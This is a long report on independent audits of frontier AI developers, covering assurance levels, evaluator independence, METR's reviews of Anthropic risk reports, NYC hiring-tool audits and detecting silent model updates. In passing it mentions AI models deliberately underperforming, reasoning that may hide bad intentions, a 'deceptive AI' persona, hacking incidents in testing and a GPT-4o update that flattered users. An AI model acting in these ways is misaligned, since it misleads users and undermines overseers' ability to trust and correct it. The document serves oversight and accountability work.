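| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware suppliers |
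| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs of all infrastructure; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in established cryptography |

At the first level, an auditor runs private tests, does limited red-teaming and interviews key staff, but relies heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, looks for signs that the model deliberately underperformed, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. At the third level, auditors also watch major decisions as the company makes them. At the fourth level, they also use attested hardware and even destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking compliance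 with an agreement between the United States and China.

Verifying that a developer left out no bad result takes a higher-level audit than verifying the score. A second-level auditor could discover that the developer had published the best of several logged runs. Ruling out a small unlogged run would take a fourth-level audit, which Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible when they wrote. They recommended the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At $600,000, a first-level audit would cost a developer at the Illinois threshold 0.12% of a year's revenue.

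According to Brundage and colleagues, some recent assessments had reached the first level by January. With enough investment, they expected the second to become feasible by mid-2026 and the third possibly in early 2027. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two rounds of risk assessments in 2026, and evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with their developers, but does not assign levels to them. No published audit appears to have claimed the second level or higher by early December.

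Some outside reviews combine features of different levels. According to MINT Research, the reviewers who investigated an OpenAI security incident in the summer worked on the company's premises and used about 1,300 transcripts. But they were there for only six days, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. An auditor who claims a particular level should therefore meet its requirements for time and scope as well as access.

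### The AEF-1 standard and the independence of evaluators

Good access is less useful if the evaluator has a reason to please the developer. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The research organisation Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

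*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises the conditions for access. Evaluators must at least be free to send any queries they choose, and ideally have access to the model's internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. These conditions apply to a particular evaluation. Adan and colleagues object that AEF-1 assumes that the evaluator already has sufficient access, and doesn't address whether the evaluator could keep working if a company withdrew its computing credits.

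AEF-1 also requires that the developer did not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and that the evaluator disclosed potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in these terms. The checklist covers whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job there. One evaluator in an outside assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the assessors could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. By contrast, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

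Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still do the assessment. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire, so the case illustrates the gap in the rule and isn't evidence of a biased assessment.

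The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), adds that evaluators who work inside companies should have no other significant business with frontier developers and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Brundage and colleagues raise the requirements with the assurance level. Their second level includes cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, which would deal with most of the employment problem. Their third level requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit, so an Illinois developer that paid its own auditor wouldn't meet it.

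AVERI accepts no cash from frontier developers or their executives, and Brundage said it took no payment for the Gemini test. It does accept free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind. This creates a much weaker dependence than a fee would, but AVERI could still lose the free use if its relationship with a developer worsened.

Evaluators who depend on voluntary access have a conflict of interest, because a developer may not invite them back if they publish a harsh report. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this. Disclosing the conflict doesn't help much, because nearly all such evaluators have it. A legal right of access would help more, but the Illinois law gives that right to whichever auditor the developer retains, and the developer can choose a different one the next year.

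## What outside reviewers found when they were given the documents

Very few outsiders have read a frontier developer's internal safety documents and published their assessments. METR has done most of this work, usually with Anthropic. Its reviews between October 2025 and November 2026 give something closer to limited than reasonable assurance, because METR relied mainly on reading documents and questioning staff.

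### The 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. The review began on August 20, 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft, marked with the passages it planned to withhold from the public and the wording it planned to put in their place. Anthropic also shared:

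- a draft of the internal review by its Stress-Testing Team
- samples of data from the alignment tests behind the Claude 4 system card
- the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its thresholds for autonomy.

The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of Opus 4.

METR then asked Anthropic to fill in an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that METR's own conclusions would depend on. It had first used such a checklist with OpenAI, when it evaluated GPT-5. For each of ten assumptions, Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain its answer. The assumptions included these:

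- No training had silently reduced an ability that counted towards Anthropic's thresholds for autonomy or AI research.
- Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training.
- METR's access was good enough to get results comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.
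- Anthropic had not held back anything else that researchers would consider essential.

Anthropic's answers were what auditors call representations, meaning statements made by the party being audited. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers, so readers don't know which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

METR took two precautions against wrong answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the completed checklist, so that an engineer who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication it had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. One interview is weak evidence. If one in five of the relevant employees knew about an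 error, METR would have needed to interview 14 of them at random for a 95% chance of reaching someone who knew, and volunteers are not a random sample. METR did not expect its methods to work against a developer that tried to game the review.

### Five follow-up questions and one corrected answer

After reading the report and the checklist, METR asked for more detail on five points.

| Point | Anthropic's response |
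|---|---|
| How Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors | Shared evidence |
| A "deceptive AI" persona that appeared in early snapshots of the model, and what Anthropic did about it | Shared evidence |
| The growth in effective compute between models (the computation needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms) | Explained its method, but METR could not verify the estimates |
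| How far training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning | Corrected its first answer |
| Whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it | Stated that it had received no reports of relevant breaches of its safety policy |

The fourth question mattered because much of Anthropic's argument relied on reading what the model wrote while it worked. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning without giving them up. The absence of bad intentions in its written reasoning would then be much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

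In the checklist, Anthropic described this pressure as negligible. METR could have accepted that answer but asked for details, which led Anthropic to investigate further, find evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revise parts of the report. METR then cited the limited training pressure in one of its remaining objections. Nothing in the review suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. An auditor can also ask for the basis of any representation that the conclusion depends on.

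An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Some of the published issues were new, so METR dropped more of its original objections than the difference between these totals. METR defines a significant issue as one that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the report's main conclusion. One of the three in the published version was METR's objection that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or training data. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

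METR also assessed what Anthropic had withheld from the public. It considered the extent of the redactions, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any redacted passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified, but asked Anthropic to summarise some withheld information about the differences in capability between models. Anthropic added some detail to the public version. Readers can't check whether a redacted passage matches its label, so this part of a review is useful even when the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

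### Counting the answers to staff surveys

The next review concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared its draft risk report on February 11, 2026 and answered more than two dozen questions. A main objection in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March, was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of its staff and reported that "0 of 16" participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools.

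Five of the 16 had originally given a different answer. Three had thought it likely, and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR found that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result, and that the follow-up might have put pressure on the five. METR couldn't judge how much this mattered without a fuller account of how Anthropic had followed up.

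There may be an innocent explanation, such as a badly worded question. But if Anthropic went back only to the five people who had said yes, the count could only fall. Asking all 16 again would have been fairer, because some of the other 11 might also have misunderstood. Even an accurate count of zero would not have been conclusive, because the staff could be wrong about the model. And if the 16 were a random sample, zero would be compatible, at the 95% level, with as many as 17% of all staff holding the opposite view.

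METR found this problem, but anyone could have done so by comparing the risk report with the system card, where Anthropic had published the original answers. Auditors should make such comparisons before they use up goodwill by requesting confidential material.

METR found another counting error in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In summarising a staff survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also criticised the survey's sample size, framing and lack of finer response options, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It judged that the section did not support the conclusion that the risk was very low, and that without other evidence it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion.

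METR agreed with the conclusion anyway. By then it had run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field. In March, METR had also written that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An unreleased model has no such record, so a reviewer would depend much more on the developer's own evidence.

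METR published two versions of each review, one of Anthropic's original report and one of the revised report. In the March review, Anthropic's revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones. For the May review, METR recommended that readers use the original version. If METR had published only the later version, readers might have credited Anthropic with analysis that it added only after METR objected.

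### Facts that never reached the public report

In private correspondence during the March review, Anthropic told METR several things that were not in the public report. One concerned a scan of Anthropic's training environments for incentives to seek power. The scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and Anthropic had done a basic human check of those. METR reduced the severity of its objection after hearing this and other details.

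Anthropic also disclosed that one set of experiments had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse than reported at carrying out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. This made METR a little less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in the other experiments. Auditors should generally treat a corrected error as some evidence that others remain, even when the correction favours the developer.

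METR thought that all five redactions in the draft risk report protected something worth protecting, although it would have published part of one passage. It did not assess whether the report should have included the facts that Anthropic disclosed only in correspondence. Checking redactions covers only what the developer wrote and then removed, so it won't reveal facts that were never in the draft.

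Collecting documents for a reviewer can also expose gaps in a developer's own searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search that found the three hacking incidents in Anthropic's testing had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, before METR had examined anything. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed without finding any other case as serious.

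### The reviews of October and November 2026

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The reviewers considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version gave them a lower opinion of the company's safeguards than the public evidence would have. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, but the omission also made the company look better.

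METR had much more access for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. The data included measures of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

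According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

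Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could worsen the danger METR was trying to measure. But readers have to accept METR's conclusion without seeing all the evidence, much as an auditor accepts a representation. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different estimate from the same data. The published evidence alone may point to a slower rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had been steady apart from one jump, but that the scores of internal models rule this out. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report. A simpler remedy would be for Anthropic to show the same evidence to a second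 evaluator and let that evaluator publish its own estimate.

On the same day, METR published a companion review of what Anthropic had written about this subject in August, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could compare the public report with a private version, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes how they differed. In the public report, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".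 From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate and might have passed a literal fact-check. But readers could not have told from it whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97, or that the company was unsure whether the true value was above or below 2. Auditors comparing public and private versions should therefore look for omitted uncertainty as well as contradictions.

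### Who could cut or block a review

The terms under which METR published its findings varied considerably. The least restrictive terms applied in early 2026, when METR assessed the risk of AI agents operating without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which none of the four could veto. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits in response to their comments.

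A company could leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't rule out that a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it removed some supporting details without a note.

METR was unusually frank about its incentives. Its work depends on good relations with the companies, and it had a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that any of this changed them. Still, if the report doesn't criticise a particular company, that is only weak evidence that METR found nothing to criticise.

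| Review | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Anthropic's pilot report | Check the text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | No changes |
| Early 2026, four companies | Withhold its own non-public facts, or leave silently | Some supporting details removed |
| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Redact the review or veto it | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
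| October 2026, misalignment | Redact the review or veto it | No redactions; minor edits after feedback |
| November 2026, research speed | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so | Most of the key evidence redacted |

A veto can matter even if the developer never uses it. The reviewer may soften a criticism to avoid a veto, and the public only sees reviews that the developer allowed. Anthropic reduced this problem in March by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, people would have asked why. Any auditor who has to accept a veto could ask for the same right, which would do little harm to an honest developer. METR wrote in March that it wanted to limit developers to redactions in future.

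METR's public account in November was no fuller despite better terms, because deeper access gave it more confidential information to leave out. This is likely to happen again. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which could make it easier for more than one evaluator to examine the same evidence.

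### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

Outside reviewers had a more direct effect on the tests in 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its weights and retrain it, and OpenAI's filters don't apply to copies run on other people's computers. The company therefore fine-tuned its own copy to be as capable as possible of biological and cyber harm, and concluded that even this version stayed below its "High" danger thresholds.

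According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the reviewers included METR and SecureBio. They read an early draft of the paper on the method and some non-public details of the training data, and questioned the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had labelled most urgent. In response, it added fine-tuning data and a new test on troubleshooting laboratory work, and replaced an outdated virology test with the current version.

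Because the reviewers saw the method before OpenAI published its results, they could get a weak test replaced. METR reviewed risk reports after Anthropic had done the testing, and its reviews mostly changed the wording of the argument or added evidence to it. OpenAI's card also separates the recommendations it adopted from those it did not, which is more informative for a later auditor than a falling number of issues. But the OpenAI review covered only the method. The reviewers read a draft and asked questions for an hour, which would not have let them confirm that OpenAI had run the tests as described or reported every result.

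### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

A developer can cooperate fully with a review and then not act on the findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to measure this. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings, of which 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to what might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

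The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly attributed it to the finding. Governments did not respond much more often. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

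The 86% may include cases where the company fixed the problem. A company might have repaired a fault without announcing it, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator, and either would count as no response. Some of METR's influence probably wouldn't count as a response either, because rewriting a section of a risk report isn't a safeguard. The study shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone acted on a finding. To find out, an auditor can list earlier outside findings about the developer and ask for the record of what the developer decided about each one, including any it decided to ignore.

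METR's case studies have the opposite weakness, since they are detailed but few. METR says on its website that it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but its published reviews of a company's own risk reports concern Anthropic. These reviews show that certain errors occur at a developer that is trying to cooperate: a wrong answer on a checklist, a survey total that hid changed answers, and a missing response counted as a no. They don't show how common such errors are at other developers. It would also be unfair to conclude that Anthropic's reports are worse than its competitors', since the mistakes are visible largely because Anthropic allowed an outside review.

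Developers that volunteer for reviews may also differ from those that don't, since one that expects an embarrassing result has a reason to decline. None of these cases tested whether METR would catch a developer that was deliberately hiding something. Payment is a smaller concern because METR is funded by donations and takes no fees for this work, although AI companies give it free access and tokens, as Chan and Huamani report.

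### What happened when New York City made audits compulsory

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for race and sex bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, which is often used as a rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases.

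For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the documents required by New York City's Local Law 144. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers initially decide for themselves whether their tools do so. An employer with no posted audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, and the paper calls this condition "null compliance".

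Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools may be that fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law did not cover them. The published audits therefore can't be used to judge hiring tools in general. METR's reviews have a similar problem because they cover only volunteers, but the problem is more surprising in New York, where the audits are supposed to be compulsory.

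New York City did little to find out which employers were breaking its law on automated hiring tools. A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied largely on complaints and had received only two. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about the tools. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

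Both sets of officials looked at the same companies under the same law, so the difference between 1 and 17 came from how carefully they looked. Illinois has avoided part of New York's problem because computing power and revenue determine which AI developers need an audit, so a developer can't escape the requirement by describing its product differently. But the state will need people to check for missing or superficial audit reports. It can't count on complaints from the public, who would rarely know that a test record was missing.

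## Models that change after they have been tested

An audit finding applies to the version of a model that the auditor examined, but the developer can change the version customers use without changing the product's name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model called `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. According to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), DeepSeek's release notes list ten releases under that name in nineteen months. At that rate, a new release would replace the audited version about two months after an annual audit.

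### What makes a model the same model

A security finding about ordinary software includes a version number or hash, so anyone can check whether it applies to their copy. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026), the names of hosted AI models don't allow this check. The paper calls a name stable over a given period, region or group of users if it always leads to the same system within that scope. A claim about a model is "bound" if the name is stable wherever people rely on the claim, and "unbound" if it isn't. An unbound claim may be true of the system the auditor tested, but nobody can tell from the name whether it applies to the system they are using.

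Which differences matter depends on the claim. A new filter makes no difference to a claim about what the bare model knows about viruses, but it could overturn a claim about how often the product refuses to discuss them. Four kinds of change can leave the public name as it was:

- Weights. The developer trains the model further or replaces it, as DeepSeek did.
- Configuration. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* relates that on March 4, 2026 the company lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium. The models inside were still called Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.
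- Serving software, meaning the programs that run the model on the provider's machines. In August 2025 Anthropic rewrote the code that picks each next word. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the new code exposed a compiler fault, which sometimes made Claude Haiku 3.5 drop the likeliest word from consideration.
- Usage. Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, describe a model that forecasts the penicillin concentration in a fermentation tank. If a factory began running its tank outside the range that the developer had tested, the forecasts could become unreliable although nobody had touched the software. A chatbot tested on single questions is in a similar position once people start using it for conversations that last for weeks.

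A matching hash of the weight files rules out only the first kind of change. To rule out the second and third, an auditor also needs version numbers for the configuration and the serving software. No version number will reveal the fourth kind.

### What public names and change logs reveal

Abraham and Bucknall examined what nine developers publish about changes to their hosted models. All nine offer model names with a date or version number, and five have documented names that stay fixed on one version. Only two publish a list of the versions that general names such as `gpt-5` currently point to. Seven of the nine also run a chatbot, and none of those seven discloses which dated version its chatbot uses.

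None of the nine lets an outsider trace an answer back to the safety tests of the version that produced it. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but programmers request dated versions such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the card doesn't specify which dated version was tested. Anthropic comes closest, because its recent model names are permanent and its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released version. But some scores for dangerous abilities are the highest across several internal versions, and customers have to trust Anthropic that the name leads to the version on the card.

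The same model name can also refer to different systems at different companies. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default and OpenAI's own service doesn't, so a refusal rate measured on one may not hold on the other. One person scored the companies for this study, although a co-author checked the evidence. The scores measure disclosure, so a company with a low score may still change its models rarely.

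OpenAI has offered a more precise identifier, a code called `system_fingerprint` that accompanies each answer and is supposed to identify the setup that produced it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names, using the same settings and account. The most consistent name, a version dated May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the most common code appeared with only 18.8% of answers. The general name `gpt-4.1` returned 223 codes. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code covers, so many of these differences may come from hardware or server software that has no effect on behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that the code can't serve as an identifier, but it only weakly suggests that the models' answers changed. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

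### Cases in which behaviour changed

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, is the best-known early study. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from about 98% to 2%. Critics, including the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version had called nearly all of them prime and the June version almost none, so the model's default answer had changed but its ability might not have. Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added numbers that weren't prime, and accuracy was 84% for the March version and 51% for the June version. They attributed part of that fall to the June version being less likely to work step by step when asked.

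The critics were right that a lower score doesn't prove a loss of ability. But the distinction between ability and behaviour matters less to an auditor than to the critics, because many safety claims are about behaviour. If a developer claims that its model refuses certain requests, the claim becomes false when the model starts complying with them, even if its abilities haven't changed.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model's name didn't change, so researchers who had tested it the week before couldn't know whether their results still held. OpenAI later admitted that its offline evaluations before the release "generally looked good" and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed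 to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, and Willison (2025) thinks that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to give the test results more weight than their judgment. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. An auditor who finds that a developer retested an update should therefore ask whether any of the tests measured the property in question.

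None of Anthropic's three faults in August and September 2025, including the compiler fault, involved a deliberate change to a model. In one of the others, the company's servers sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines set up for much longer documents. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests from August 5. A routine change in how Anthropic spread the load then increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic's tests didn't detect the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The low initial rate would probably also have made it hard to detect with a benchmark. At 0.8%, a test of 500 questions would have sent about four of them to the wrong machines, and even four wrong answers would have lowered the score by less than a percentage point.

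The faults also caused some users persistent trouble and others none, because a user whose request reached the wrong machine was likely to be sent back there. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. An auditor testing from a single account or through a single cloud provider could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

The lower reasoning effort in Claude Code was the first of three changes that caused complaints in spring 2026. On March 26 Anthropic introduced a bug that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions and normally 100 words in a final answer. It had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no harm, but one test in a later, broader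 set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. None of the three changes affected Anthropic's programming interface, so an auditor who tested the models there, as many do, would have missed them.

Users noticed the problems first, as they had in 2025. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files from Claude Code and found that the model had shifted from reading code before changing it to changing it straight away. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in Laurenzo's analysis, though the symptoms match closely. The staff who might have caught the problems were using different builds from the public. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use. It has now also promised to have more staff use the public build.

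### How an outsider can check for a change

An outsider who can't see the weights can still compare a model's answers with answers from the model that the auditor tested. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test, which an auditor could use as follows:

1. During the audit, save about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, with the sampling settings.
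2. Later, send the same prompts with the same settings to the service that customers use, and collect as many answers again.
3. For each prompt, count how often two answers have the same token in the same position, first for pairs within each set and then for pairs that mix the two sets.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets at random, many times over, and repeat the count. If the real sets differ more than 95% of the shuffled ones do, conclude that the model has changed.

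The shuffling accounts for random variation. A model can give different answers each time, so the test checks whether the two sets differ by more than this variation. In simulations, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as a watermark or weights stored at lower precision. Gao and colleagues then applied it, for less than $1 per check, to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. The test flagged 11 of them as differing from the weights Meta had released. At the 5% error level used in the simulations, chance alone would flag one or two.

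The test was much less likely to notice some changes, such as a mild reduction in precision from 32 bits to 16. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's chance of detecting reduced precision in smaller models was always below 20% and usually close to 5%, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. The paper also found that faithful copies of a model could look quite different when companies ran them with different software. *CertClaim* (2026) similarly objects that several such tests compare a service with the claimed model in only one configuration, so an honest provider that changes its system prompt looks like one that has swapped the model.

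Later methods are more sensitive, but most of them need more access. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer from the service among many from a trusted copy of the model, so it suits open models or auditors who get a copy from the developer. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests like this, which compare the overall spread of answers, from checks that use the same random seed as the service. With a shared seed, a trusted copy should produce nearly the same text as the service, which removes most of the random variation. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only some providers reveal these probabilities.

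*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids both requirements. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model nearly always begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word. For a few prompts, however, two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the model's weights is enough to break the tie, and the model then gives only one of them. The auditor finds several of these prompts by trial and error, then checks from time to time whether both words still appear.

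Suppose each of five such prompts produces either of two words with equal probability, and the auditor sends each prompt three times. If the model has not changed, all three answers to a given prompt will match a quarter of the time. This will happen for all five prompts in only about one in a thousand checks, so it would be strong evidence of a change.

In trials on nine small open models, the method scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The test by Gao and colleagues, adapted to the same setting, scored 0.61 at a similar cost and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched an entry in the public change log of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.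 The services were cheap, so the rate may not apply to the leading developers. The method failed to find suitable prompts for about a fifth of a larger group of services, and it can't work where a model hides its first words of reasoning.

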